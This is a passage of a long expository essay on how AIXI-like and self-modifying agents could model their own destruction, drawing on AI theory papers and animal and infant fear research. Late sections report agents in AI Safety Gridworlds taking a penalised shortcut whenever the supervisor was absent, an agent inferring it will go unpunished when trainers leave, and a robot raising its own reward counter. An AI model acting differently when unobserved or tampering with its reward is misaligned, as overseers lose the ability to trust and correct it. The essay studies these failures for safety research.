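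Bensinger wrote that his criticism of AIXI would be very wrong if AIXI started without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one. He granted that AIXI's list of programs includes some that simulate experts on AIXI, who could give it good advice. But he doubted whether AIXI would ever give those programs enough weight, since it favors programs that predict its observations, and a simpler program might have predicted past observations equally well. The examples from V_V and dankane make it plausible that AIXI could learn to be careful, but they don't show that it would learn this before a fatal accident.

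### Missing probability as the chance of death

The silent programs can make AIXI's probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. Suppose that, for some history and action, programs with half of the total weight predict one picture, programs with 3/8 predict another, and programs with the remaining 1/8 return nothing. The probabilities then add up to only 7/8. Mathematicians call a set of probabilities that may add up to less than 1 a semimeasure. AIXI has to work with semimeasures because no algorithm can identify and remove all the silent programs.

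Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 1/8 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die at that step. For a history h, an action a and possible next observations e (each including its reward), the probability of death is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where ν is the agent's semimeasure and the sum runs over all possible e. The interpretation follows from how the model defines an agent, as a rule that maps each history ending in an observation to an action. If no further observation arrives, the rule has nothing to work on, and the agent never acts again.

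They also consider a second definition, in which death is a state that the agent can't leave and in which it receives the same observation and reward forever. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves identically under both definitions if the reward in that state is 0. The second definition adds terms for the time after death to the sum of expected rewards, but these are all 0, so the total is the same. AIXI therefore doesn't need Xia's DEATH symbol to take death into account.

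This result weakens the anvil problem, since AIXI's calculation does include its possible destruction. But the theorem concerns how AIXI treats missing probability, and doesn't guarantee that the missing probability falls on the actions that would destroy it. AIXI might assign a 1/8 chance of silence to a harmless action and almost none to the anvil.

### Rewards below zero

Because death has a reward of 0, subtracting a constant from every other reward can make an agent choose to die. Suppose an agent knows its environment, receives a reward of 0.6 at every step, and has one action that would kill it at once. If its value is the discounted average of its future rewards, staying alive is worth 0.6 and dying is worth 0, so it stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward it receives, staying alive is worth −0.4. Dying is still worth 0, because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract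 from, so the agent will kill itself at the first opportunity.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the agent's choices. Martin and colleagues prove that this fails for agents that use semimeasures. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. The designer can prevent this reversal by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others. In the example, death would then be worth −1, and the agent would again prefer to live.

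A designer could cause the problem by accident. For example, a designer might give the warehouse robot −1 for each late parcel and 0 for each punctual one. If the robot expects always to have some late parcels, every future in which it keeps working has a negative value. A memory manager that crashes the robot half the time and otherwise changes nothing would halve the expected penalties. The earlier rule for acceptable risks depends on the future having a positive value. If the value is negative, the robot would accept a dangerous change because of the chance that it would crash.

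Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this behaviour as a safeguard. An AI designed to prefer death might destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

### Death or ignorance

A program may also stop producing output because it is a poor predictor, and then its stopping is no evidence that the agent will die. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

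They describe a "perilous" environment that shows how much may depend on the choice. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2^(−t), so the first counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. If silence means death, always taking action 2 is worth

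2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so the agent prefers the safe action.

If silence means ignorance, the agent needs another way to evaluate the unknown continuation. One pessimistic method that Wyeth and Hutter study assumes the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow. The worst reward in this environment is 1, so an agent that takes action 2 assumes a reward of 1 at every step after the silence begins. The total is 1 if the silence begins at the first step (probability 1/2), 1.5 if it begins at the second (probability 1/4), and 1.75 if it begins at the third (probability 1/8). Averaged over every step at which the silence could begin, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, and the agent now prefers the dangerous action.

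Another method is to ignore silent programs and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Action 2 then appears to give a reward of 2 every time, so its value is 2. In this example, only the agent that treats silence as death protects itself. A pessimistic agent would act like that agent if the lowest possible reward were 0, because the worst continuation would then be an endless series of zeros.

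Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI to goals other than collecting rewards. The agent can assign a value to a whole history, including one that ends. The designer must then decide how good or bad it is for the agent to die after a particular history, instead of leaving the value of death at 0 by default. This would help with a robot whose death harms people, if the robot can recognise the histories in which it is about to die.

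### Why survivors become confident

An agent's estimate of its own risk changes as it survives. Suppose the robot regards two hypotheses as equally likely. Under one, its daily restart is safe. Under the other, each restart has a 10 per cent chance of destroying it, and everything else is the same. It puts the risk of the first restart at 5 per cent. Each restart it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. The probability of that hypothesis is about 26 per cent after 10 restarts and about 0.5 per cent after 50. The robot then puts the risk of the next restart at about 0.05 per cent, although the real risk is still 10 per cent if the dangerous hypothesis is true.

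Martin and colleagues prove in general that the more danger AIXI has survived, the safer it believes it is. They compare a risky environment with a safe version of it, made by rescaling the risky environment's probabilities to add up to 1. As long as AIXI lives, the weight of the risky environment relative to the safe one never rises, and it falls whenever AIXI survives a step that could have killed it. Only AIXI's death could raise that relative weight.

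They also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of destruction from the actions it actually takes goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true risk. An agent with a constant 10 per cent risk almost certainly won't survive long enough for its estimate to get close to zero, so for real agents the gradual decline in the estimate is the more important result.

The robot's calculation is correct. If 1,000 robots have a safe restart and 1,000 have a dangerous one, then after 50 restarts all of the first group and about 5 of the second will still be running. Each survivor should therefore estimate the chance that its restart is dangerous at about 5 in 1,005. A survivor from the second group happens to have misleading evidence, and any agent that reasons correctly from the same hypotheses and experience will be just as confident that its restart is safe.

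This confidence need not extend to actions that the agent has never taken. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. If it always stays, its survival is no evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is deadly, so that hypothesis keeps its weight. They conclude that AIXI may be certain it will live forever while still believing that it could die by acting differently. Similarly, after replacing its route planner forty times, the warehouse robot could conclude that such replacements are safe without changing its opinion of the memory manager, unless its prior links the two. If the robot began with a reasonable fear of changing its memory manager, it can keep that fear without trying the change.

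### Putting the agent inside its own model

The repairs so far leave AIXI outside the world it models. Moving it inside is technically difficult because AIXI is uncomputable in a stronger sense than any environment on its list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI would therefore not be on the list. Proofs that assume the true environment is on the list wouldn't apply to such an environment. AIXItl has a similar problem, since it is longer than any program it considers.

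In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way of placing AIXI inside its environment. Their "joint AIXI" treats its actions and observations as one sequence and expects a single set of rules to explain both. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment that returns each digit the agent sends. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct next digit repeatedly falls clearly below 1, however long it has watched the environment copy its digits. The probability of the wrong digit approaches 0, so the two sum to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret this kind of gap as a chance of death. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem. But an adversary chooses the actions in the proof, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint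 AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also prove that rescaling its probabilities to sum to 1 removes the failure in every deterministic environment. Rescaling would also remove the gap that can represent death, so it may help with learning but harm self-preservation.

Other researchers have placed the agent inside its environment in different ways. Reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about machines that themselves use the oracle, so the agent can appear among its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but because it assumes unlimited computation, they can't say how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Another version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Orseau and Ring went furthest and described an agent as a collection of bits in the memory of the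 machine that computes its world. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

A more modest proposal keeps AIXI's hypotheses and changes how it interprets its own past. Fox's entry mentions an argument that carefully defining AIXI's "off-policy" behaviour may solve the anvil problem in practice. Off-policy behaviour is what an agent does after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. For example, engineers might hold a magnet to the robot's processor, causing it to raise its right arm when its program had chosen the left.

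Under the usual definition, AIXI takes the recorded actions as given and looks for the best way to continue. It learns nothing about the processor from the raised right arm, just as a player who takes over the controller from a careless friend learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves.

Under the alternative definition, AIXI ignores the record of its actions. It calculates from its past observations what it would have chosen at each step and assumes that it did choose this. If it calculates that it chose to raise its left arm but its camera shows the right arm rising, it has to explain the difference, and a good explanation is that magnets near the processor alter its commands. When something interferes with its actions in a computable way, this version of AIXI provably receives the same observations with the same probabilities as an undisturbed AIXI in a world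 whose laws include the interference. Since AIXI can learn such laws, it could infer from many harmless disturbances that crushing the processor would block all its commands permanently.

The proposal depends on someone arranging those harmless disturbances first. It also assumes a nearly perfect approximation of AIXI. A real program's past choices would differ from its recalculated ones simply because it had less time to compute when it made them. The agent must also remember its observations correctly, because it recalculates its choices from them. The proposal therefore protects a robot better against a faulty arm controller than against a faulty memory manager, which could overwrite the stored observations.

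### What knowing its own program would not settle

The anonymous AIXI specialist objected that any learner may fail to recognise a deadly act beforehand, even if it knows its own algorithm. The specialist also saw no important difference between receiving no more observations and receiving a black picture and the worst reward forever, and AIXI can predict the latter. The specialist believed that no agent can completely understand its own workings, but had no formal proof of this.

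Kosoy's two worlds support the specialist on the main point. If the robot had a reflective oracle, its hypotheses would include its own program and everything that could happen to it, so it could represent its own destruction perfectly. Faced again with the two untested drafts, it would still have a 50 per cent chance of choosing the fatal one. Any agent that learns by updating probabilities, not just AIXI, will also grow more confident as it survives.

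Bensinger's criticism holds for a smaller set of errors, which a different design could avoid. AIXI plans as if its formula will keep choosing its actions after its hardware has changed. It values death at 0 even when a designer has shifted every other reward. It may also give a tiny weight to the hypothesis that it will be destroyed, because of the language it uses to measure simplicity. These errors matter most when the agent already has good evidence of danger. If the robot knows that the draft frees storage still in use, an embedded agent could conclude that its own program will crash, while AIXI might conclude only that a machine in the warehouse is about to fail.

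## Fear that is present before any experience

People avoid many deadly things they have never tried, such as dropping an anvil on their own head, and readers of Bensinger's dialogue have raised this as an objection. If people are born knowing what would kill them, a designer could give AIXI similar knowledge, and its ignorance about anvils would only be a gap in its prior. The objection depends on how much people and animals know from the start and how they came to know it.

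Adults are a poor test of whether fear is innate, because they have seen or heard about other people's deaths, which could explain all their caution. Biologists therefore look at young animals that have never encountered the danger. A response is innate if an animal shows it without any experience of the thing it responds to. An innate response can first appear after birth, as teeth usually do.

### How a lineage keeps what dead animals could not learn

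Suppose that 1,000 birds hatch in each generation in a forest with a deadly snake, and that 10 birds in the first generation have an inherited aversion to the snake's pattern. Birds with the aversion never attack a snake, while 10 per cent of the others attack one and die before they can breed. If the two kinds otherwise survive and breed equally well, the ratio of averse birds to the rest grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per generation. It starts at 1 to 99, and after 87 generations about 99 per cent of the birds have the aversion. By then the snakes have killed about 4,400 birds, and the aversion has spread without any bird learning it from experience.

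The same arithmetic made the warehouse robot more confident with each restart it survived, but a lineage exposed to the same kind of risk becomes more cautious, because each generation multiplies the odds that a bird is fearless by 0.9.

This works only if a few birds already have the aversion by chance and pass it on. If all 1,000 birds were identical, the snakes would kill 100 of them in every generation and the next generation would be no more careful. A fleet of robots that all run the same program has the same problem unless somebody changes the program.

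### Birds that avoid a snake they have never met

Zoologists came across the problem of the fatal trial while trying to explain the colours of coral snakes. These small snakes of the American tropics have rings of red, yellow and black, and their venom can kill a small bird in minutes. Several less dangerous snakes in the same region have similar rings. One explanation is that predators learn to avoid coral snakes and then avoid anything that looks like them. The zoologist Wickler objected that a predator can't learn from a bite that kills it. He proposed that the deadly snakes copy the mildly venomous ones, whose bites a predator can survive and remember.

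*Innate Recognition of Coral Snake Pattern by a Possible Avian Predator* (Smith, 1975) tested a simpler possibility, that some predators avoid the pattern without learning. Susan Smith took nine young turquoise-browed motmots, tropical relatives of the kingfisher, from their nests in Costa Rica when they were 6 to 20 days old and raised them until they could catch their own prey. She then put painted wooden cylinders, about 8 cm long, on their cage floors and counted pecks for five minutes.

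The birds pecked 89 times at a green cylinder with blue rings and 60 times at a yellow one with lengthwise red stripes. They never pecked at a yellow cylinder with red rings. Every bird flew to the opposite corner of the cage, and many gave alarm calls. The striped cylinder had the same amounts of red and yellow as the ringed one, so neither the colours nor the rings alone deterred the birds. Smith also painted only one end of some cylinders. When that end had red and yellow rings, about 80 per cent of the 79 pecks were at the other end. When it had green and blue rings, two thirds of the pecks were on the rings.

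Motmots nest in burrows, so these birds could not have seen the pattern before Smith took them. Wickler's theory requires predators to survive an encounter with a patterned snake and learn from it, but Smith knew of no mildly poisonous snake with the pattern in that area. Nine motmots from four broods is a small sample, and since each brood shared a cage, one frightened bird could have alarmed the others. But neither problem easily explains the difference between 0 pecks and 60 or 89. In 1977 Smith reported that inexperienced great kiskadees, which are large flycatchers, recognise the pattern too.

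The motmots inherit something much narrower than a fear of death. They fled from a painted stick, and because they never pecked it, they could not discover that it was harmless. An agent with a dogmatic prior remains afraid for the same reason. Harmless kingsnakes benefit from this kind of mistake. A field test by David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig, described in UT Austin's *snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001), found that their resemblance to coral snakes protects them only where coral snakes also live. Predators elsewhere attack ringed snakes freely, and a predator that moved into coral snake habitat might die before it learned to avoid them.

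### Mice and an approaching shadow

Yilmaz and Meister (2013) show how exact an innate cue can be in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*. They put laboratory mice one at a time in an open box with a screen for a ceiling and a small nest in one corner. The screen stayed plain grey for ten minutes, then showed a black disc directly above the mouse. The disc grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the mouse's field of view in a quarter of a second, much as a diving hawk would appear to. It appeared 15 times, with half-second pauses.

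Most of the ten mice in the first group ran to the nest, three of them before the disc reached full size. The others froze, often until the display ended. This was their first exposure to the disc, so they could not have learned these reactions from earlier encounters with it.

Small changes to the display removed most of the effect. When Yilmaz and Meister showed the same disc on a screen beneath the floor, no mouse fled. None fled within a second when shown a growing white disc, a shrinking white disc, a disc that darkened without growing, or a black disc that grew ten times more slowly. A mouse therefore inherits a response to something dark that grows overhead at about the right speed, and a hawk that approached some other way might not trigger it.

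Even this response varies with the animal's circumstances. Mice housed at Harvard always fled and never froze, unlike those at the California Institute of Technology. The experimenters suspected that differences in housing had affected the animals' internal state. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* also reports how the chance of escape changes with age in mice that have never seen the disc.

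### Whether infants are born afraid of heights

The evidence about people is weaker. In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk introduced the visual cliff, a large drop covered with solid glass, so an infant sees an edge but can't fall over it. They concluded that animals and human infants avoid a drop the first time anyone can test them. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* disputes this for infants. For some time after they begin to crawl, many would fall off a bed or a staircase if their mothers didn't stop them. An infant can't choose whether to cross the glass until it can crawl, and by then it has begun to gather experience.

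Later results support this criticism. *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants’ Avoidance Behaviour* (Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues, 2020) summarises studies in which 60 to 80 per cent of experienced crawlers avoided the deep side of the visual cliff, compared with 30 to 50 per cent of new crawlers. When researchers lowered infants onto the deep side, heart rates rose significantly in those who could crawl but not in those who couldn't yet.

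The glass can mislead researchers. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, discuss a famous experiment in which mothers stood at the far side and made a fearful face. No infant crossed to its mother, so the experimenters concluded that the infants had avoided the cliff. But 11 of the 17 had moved onto the glass before turning back, and would have fallen at a real edge.

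In *Fear in infancy*, LoBue and Adolph (2019) extend the doubt to snakes, spiders and strangers. They argue that adults too readily interpret an infant's behaviour as fear, when it is a mixture of responses that depend on the situation, learning and what the thing looks like. This doesn't conflict with the results for motmots and mice, since species differ. Scientific American contrasts human babies with mountain goats, which are born knowing where to climb. A young goat on a cliff has little chance to learn by falling, while a human infant usually has someone to catch it.

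People might inherit a readiness to learn certain fears rather than the fears themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Aren't Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes* describes evidence that people have to learn to fear spiders and snakes but do so very quickly, and that both people and monkeys learn to fear some ancient threats more easily than other things. Someone with this readiness needs fewer experiences to learn a fear, but still needs at least one. If the snake is deadly, they have to learn from someone else's misfortune or alarm, as monkeys do when they learn fear by watching other monkeys.

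### Infants who step over the edge when they learn to walk

Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, removed the glass. They built a platform beside a real drop, adjustable to any height up to 90 cm, which was more than the infants' own height. Adults at the bottom called to each infant and offered toys and snacks, while an experimenter stayed beside the infant to catch it.

Sixteen experienced crawlers, all 12 months old, refused to crawl over drops that were too high for them. Seventeen new walkers of the same age repeatedly stepped over the edge, even on half of the trials with a 90 cm drop. Eighteen experienced walkers, aged 18 months, refused to walk over risky drops but found another way down, such as backing over the edge feet first. Since the crawlers and the new walkers were the same age, general maturity can't explain the difference.

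Karasik and colleagues repeated the test with 30 other infants. The novice walkers had crawled for about three and a half months on average, but they still fell while trying to walk over impossibly high drops, and they followed their mothers' warnings inconsistently. A lack of crawling experience therefore does not by itself explain why new walkers fall.

In *Specificity of Learning*, Adolph (2000) found a similar loss among infants of a single age. She tested nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap in a familiar sitting posture and a less familiar crawling posture, varying which came first. While sitting, they avoided reaching over gaps that were too wide for them. While crawling, the same infants fell into such gaps as they reached. They could see the gap in both postures, so they must have lacked knowledge of what their bodies could do while crawling. Adolph suggests that each posture has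 its own control system, and that an infant has to learn its limits again for each one.

An experiment with bridges points the same way. According to the British Psychological Society, toddlers hesitated or refused to cross when a bridge was too narrow, but the height of the drop beneath it did not affect how they crossed. They could tell a small drop from a large one, because after refusing a very narrow bridge they would climb down into a small drop but not a large one. They seem to have judged how likely they were to fall and ignored how badly a fall would hurt. An experimenter was there to prevent falls, so the harm may have been small, but an agent that did the same when falls could be fatal would take far too many risks.

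Carolina Burnay and her collaborators reached a different conclusion about walking. In their 2020 study, they tested 58 crawlers and 44 walkers at a real drop and at the edge of a tub of water. Each infant faced each edge only once and wore a harness, so no adult had to stay close beside it. Among the walkers, infants with more crawling experience were more likely to avoid both edges, while walking experience made no such difference. In a second study, Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues followed 25 infants over several months (*Experienced crawlers avoid real and water drop-offs, even when they are walking*, 2021). The infants avoided both edges as experienced crawlers and behaved no differently after about three weeks of walking.

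The two groups used such different methods that both could be right. Kretch and Adolph gave infants many trials at gradually changing heights, with adults urging them on, while Burnay's group gave them a single trial. Repeated rescues might make infants reckless, although Karasik and colleagues reply that infants become more cautious over repeated testing. The single trial is closer to a real cliff, where a fall may leave no chance to try again. On the present evidence, some knowledge of danger carries over to a new way of moving, but some of it may not.

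For an agent that modifies itself, this is more worrying than the absence of a fear. Suppose the warehouse robot has learned to brake half a metre before the edge of the loading dock, the distance it needs to stop at its usual speed of 1 metre per second. It then installs a motor controller that doubles its speed, and the controller passes every test. But stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the robot now needs 2 metres to stop, and it drives off the dock while following a rule that had always kept it safe. The edit was dangerous only because it made the robot's braking rule wrong.

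In SRCD's *Infants' Avoidance of Drop-Off Reflects Specific Motor Ability, Not Fear* (2012), Adolph advises parents to take special care when a new skill is emerging. The robot could likewise treat its old safety margins as doubtful after any change to its motors, sensors or control program. This would require knowing which margins depended on which parts.

### Why false alarms are worth having

Motmots flee from sticks, and mice run from a picture of a disc. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why natural selection favours defences that are so easily triggered. A smoke detector that sounds whenever someone burns toast is a nuisance, but people can die if it stays silent during a fire.

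Let C_R be the cost of a defensive response, such as running away, and C_D the cost of failing to respond when the danger is real. Let p be the probability that it is real. An animal that responds pays C_R whether or not there is any danger. One that ignores the sign pays C_D with probability p, or p × C_D on average. If responding protects the animal completely, it should therefore respond whenever

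p > C_R / C_D.

In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that a lion might have made. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do as much harm as losing 10,000. The animal should therefore run if the chance of a lion is greater than 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 escapes are unnecessary, but the animal is still right to make them. Louder or closer noises produce a smaller share of false alarms, because a lion is more likely to have made them.

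*An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* applies the same reasoning to the body's other defences. People can often take painkillers or fever medicine without harm, which suggests that the body produces more pain and fever than most situations require. Blocking a defence can occasionally cause severe harm, though, and Nesse mentions patients who develop pneumonia after surgery because drugs suppressed their cough too much.

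The earlier rule for how much risk a self-modification is worth is the smoke-detector rule in another form. If the robot refuses an edit that would improve its future value by a proportion g, it loses g. If it installs a fatal edit, it loses everything it could have had afterwards, which is 1 + g. Dividing the first loss by the second gives the earlier threshold, g/(1 + g), which is about 1 per cent for a 1 per cent improvement. About 99 in 100 of the edits just above that threshold would have been harmless, so an engineer who reviewed the refusals might conclude that the robot was broken.

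Better information reduces false alarms without adding danger. An animal that can tell a lion's footsteps from the wind doesn't need to run from the wind. The robot has no comparable cue. A safe memory manager may look almost identical to a fatal one, and if every draft seems equally suspicious, a sensitive alarm will stop every edit.

Natural selection also sets the threshold for fear by what benefits a lineage on average. A lineage can survive the loss of some members, much as the owner of a thousand robots can accept losses that the owner of one can't. An inherited fear can therefore be too weak for an individual whose main goal is to stay alive, even though most of the alarms it raises are false.

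### Dangers that no ancestor met

The comparison between animals and self-modifying agents fails in several ways. The birds in the forest needed 87 generations and about 4,400 deaths to acquire their aversion, and the snake had to look the same throughout. If a manufacturer released new software for its robots every month, 87 versions would take more than seven years. By then engineers would probably have rewritten the memory manager several times, so an aversion to the versions that killed the earliest robots could be useless.

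Innate fear also requires the hazard to have a sign that the animal can sense in time. A coral snake has coloured rings and a hawk casts a growing shadow, so the animal can respond to either before contact. Fatal edits to a program have no such sign to distinguish them from harmless ones. A wrong character in a memory manager is visible in the code, but only a program that already understands what the code does can recognize the error.

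Even an ancient hazard with an obvious sign may not produce a reliable fear. People have always lived beside water, and Burnay and colleagues note that drowning is the second leading cause of death from accidental injury among children worldwide. Yet in an experiment they cite, 69 per cent of children aged one to four fell or jumped into water while trying to get a toy that was out of reach. Perhaps parents have usually protected children well enough that there was little selection for a fear of water. Whatever the reason, an agent can't conclude that something is safe just because it feels no fear of it.

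Some changes to the self even attract the animal they harm. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain would repeatedly press a lever to give themselves small electric shocks there. In an experiment Routtenberg and Lindy published in 1965, hungry rats had one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Some rats chose the stimulation to the point of starvation.

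No ancestor of these rats had ever had an electrode in its brain, so natural selection could not have given them a fear of the lever. They didn't learn to fear it from experience either. Animals normally learn what to avoid because harmful things feel bad, but the current acted directly on the system that makes things feel good. Every press felt like a success, and the harm came later and felt like ordinary hunger. A robot that found a way to increase its own reward counter could likewise keep doing so while its battery ran down.

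The rats are an imperfect example of self-modification, because the experimenters implanted the electrodes and a rat could eat again once they took the lever away. By the definition used here, though, a rat that presses the lever briefly changes its own hardware through its actions. The case is a warning about relying on learning where an agent has no built-in fear, because some modifications affect the learning itself.

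### What a designer could build in

Unlike natural selection, designers can add a fear before anything has died. The simplest way is to give the robot a list of parts it will not change, which could include its memory manager, its reward counter and the routine that restores old versions. The robot's refusal would be immediate and require no understanding, like a motmot's flight from red and yellow rings. The list would also prevent the lever-pressing rat's mistake, provided a designer had anticipated it.

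A list goes out of date as the agent changes. If the robot moves half of the memory manager's work into a file called "storage", a rule that protects the old file no longer protects the function that matters. Like the infant who has learned to walk, the robot then has a precaution that fits its previous form. The designer could forbid reorganising the code too, but each added prohibition reduces the benefit of letting the robot modify itself.

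In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes training AIXI instead of giving it a list. A human supervisor would lower AIXI's reward a little as it began to lift an anvil over its head, and raise the reward as it moved away from the rim of a volcano. With enough such lessons, AIXI might come to fear plausible dangers without ever understanding death. Rob replies that experience gives no warning of some dangers until it is too late. A volcano gets hotter as the robot approaches, so the supervisor can match small punishments to the rising heat. Switching from the old memory manager to the new one has no similar halfway point unless the designer creates one.

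A designer might instead build in a general aversion to changes that the robot can't undo. This would cover hazards that nobody had listed and wouldn't depend on file names. But the robot often can't tell whether a change is reversible without already knowing whether it is safe. A memory manager that crashes the robot after a week, for instance, looks reversible on the day it is installed. The aversion is more useful when the robot can check reversibility separately, such as by confirming that an outside device holds a working copy of the old program.

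The aversion also has to tolerate some permanent effects. Every trip wears down the robot's wheels, and every recharge wears down its battery. An aversion strong enough to prevent this wear would keep the robot in its dock, where its battery would age anyway. The aversion also would not have saved the starving rats, because each pulse of current ended almost at once and looked reversible, while the damage built up through the choices that followed.

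The most flexible thing to build in is a prior, which gives the robot an initial estimate of the danger and lets experience adjust it. Suppose the designer starts the robot with an estimate equivalent to having seen 20 edits, 10 of them fatal. After n safe edits of its own, it puts the risk of the next one at

10 / (20 + n).

Forty successful changes to the route planner reduce the estimated risk from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. If the prior treats all edits as one kind, the same estimate applies to the memory manager. After 91 successful changes, the estimate falls just below 9.1 per cent, the highest risk worth taking for a 10 per cent improvement, and the robot installs its new memory manager even though none of the evidence concerned memory. If the prior treats the two kinds of edit as unrelated, the estimate for the memory manager stays at 50 per cent however many changes to the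 route planner succeed. The robot will then refuse any new memory manager that would not at least double its future value, including most repairs.

The designer therefore has to decide how much one kind of experience counts towards another. Adolph and Burnay disagree about this for infants. If each safe route planner counted as half a safe memory manager, the risk after 91 successes would be 10/65.5, or about 15 per cent, and the robot would still wait. The robot could similarly discount everything it learned before a major change to its body or program, which would make it cautious again after each change. That would protect it at the loading dock if it knew that its motor controller had changed. But after an accidental change that left no trace in its logs, it would still rely on its old experience without discounting it.

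## Learning from small changes that can be undone

The warehouse robot could also learn about a dangerous kind of change by making mild versions of it first. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how a beginner learns to fly a radio-controlled helicopter. The beginner lifts the helicopter barely off the ground and puts it down again a few times. Until they become more skilled, they keep it low enough that it would land safely if switched off.

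The method works for helicopters because the danger grows gradually with height and a wobble at ten centimetres resembles one at ten metres. An agent that experiments on itself needs changes that are mild enough to undo but similar enough to the fatal ones for it to learn something about them.

### Training with barely safe damage

Xia's plan to lower AIXI's reward as it nears a volcano would teach it about dangers in its surroundings. In the same dialogue, Bensinger has her extend the plan to AIXI's own hardware. Engineers in a controlled laboratory would make many changes that are only just safe, such as holding a magnet to one fuse so that AIXI notices its right arm slowing down. Xia expects AIXI to end up with a correct model of its hardware, and the engineers would release it only then. They could also teach it to improve itself by rewarding it whenever it began something that looked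 like an upgrade.

Rob had already objected that some dangers give no warning, and his example shows that this is a bigger problem for agents with some jobs than with others. Trainers can keep a cancer-research robot away from cliffs by punishing it whenever it goes near one, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, so it needs to know exactly which movements would destroy it.

He also points out that AIXI would learn what its trainers believe to be deadly. If it found a threat so exotic that it expected its trainers to overlook it, it would expect no punishment and have no reason to stay away. Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers punish every edit to the memory manager but don't know that the logging routine uses the same storage. The robot will learn that it can edit the logging routine freely. One reply in the dialogue is that AIXI generalises so well that, after meeting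 eight deadly things that hurt more as it approached, it would recognise the ninth. That helps only if the ninth also hurts on approach, and the robot feels no such warning as it approaches the logging routine.

Mild punishments may also fail to teach AIXI about permanent loss. Suppose it has never lost more than 10 units of reward near a cliff, and it sees a 1 per cent chance of finding 10,000 units at the bottom. If it expects the fall to cost about 10 units, jumping appears to be worth

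0.01 × 10,000 − 10 = 90,

so it jumps. Xia suggests making the punishments grow in a sequence, so that AIXI predicts an enormous one at the end. Rob answers that this final punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still hope to get, and that fear of it might then dominate everything AIXI did. The trainers would also be relying on an excellent predictor to make a false prediction, since no punishment follows a fatal fall.

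Xia's most extreme version is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Rob thinks this false belief would either lead AIXI to other false beliefs or be dropped once AIXI had gathered enough evidence. AIXI seems less likely to drop the belief if fear keeps it from gathering that evidence, but then the trainers have to hope that it fears only the right things.

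AIXI might also stop applying the lesson when the trainers leave. It would notice that their hands move towards a button just before each punishment, and it could infer that it won't be punished when no hands are present. Rob expects a good Bayesian to test this by going to the edge alone.

An experiment supports him on this point. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. On one board, a short path to the goal crosses a yellow square where the agent loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The experimenters wanted the agent to take the long path every time. Both learning programs they trained, A2C and Rainbow, took the short path whenever the supervisor was absent.

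The programs had lost nothing by doing so, because the yellow square was harmless without the supervisor. A cliff is dangerous whether or not anyone is watching, so the same inference would kill Rob's agent. Leike and colleagues mention random inspections as a possible remedy, but these would help only if the agent couldn't tell when one was under way.

### An agent that experiments on its own computer

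An agent might also run such experiments without a trainer. One reader of Yudkowsky's posts imagined AIXI running on a laptop that it can see and touch. AIXI flips a single bit in the laptop's memory and suddenly sees blue. After more tests like this, it infers that the laptop produces its experiences, so it keeps anvils away from the laptop.

AIXI can flip a bit back only if the laptop still works afterwards. If one bit in 10,000 would crash the laptop for good when flipped, AIXI has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 tests on bits chosen at random. To do better, it would have to know which parts of the memory it could safely disturb, which is part of what it was running the tests to learn.

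Another commenter thought that even careful tests could mislead AIXI, because its model of the world leaves out the calculation that chooses its actions. AIXI would learn from its tests that the circuits carrying its actions to the outside world are vital, but the circuits that choose those actions would appear only to use power and give off heat. This AIXI wouldn't drop an anvil on the laptop, but it might remove the circuits that choose its actions. If its processor became faster, it might also conclude that the world had slowed down.

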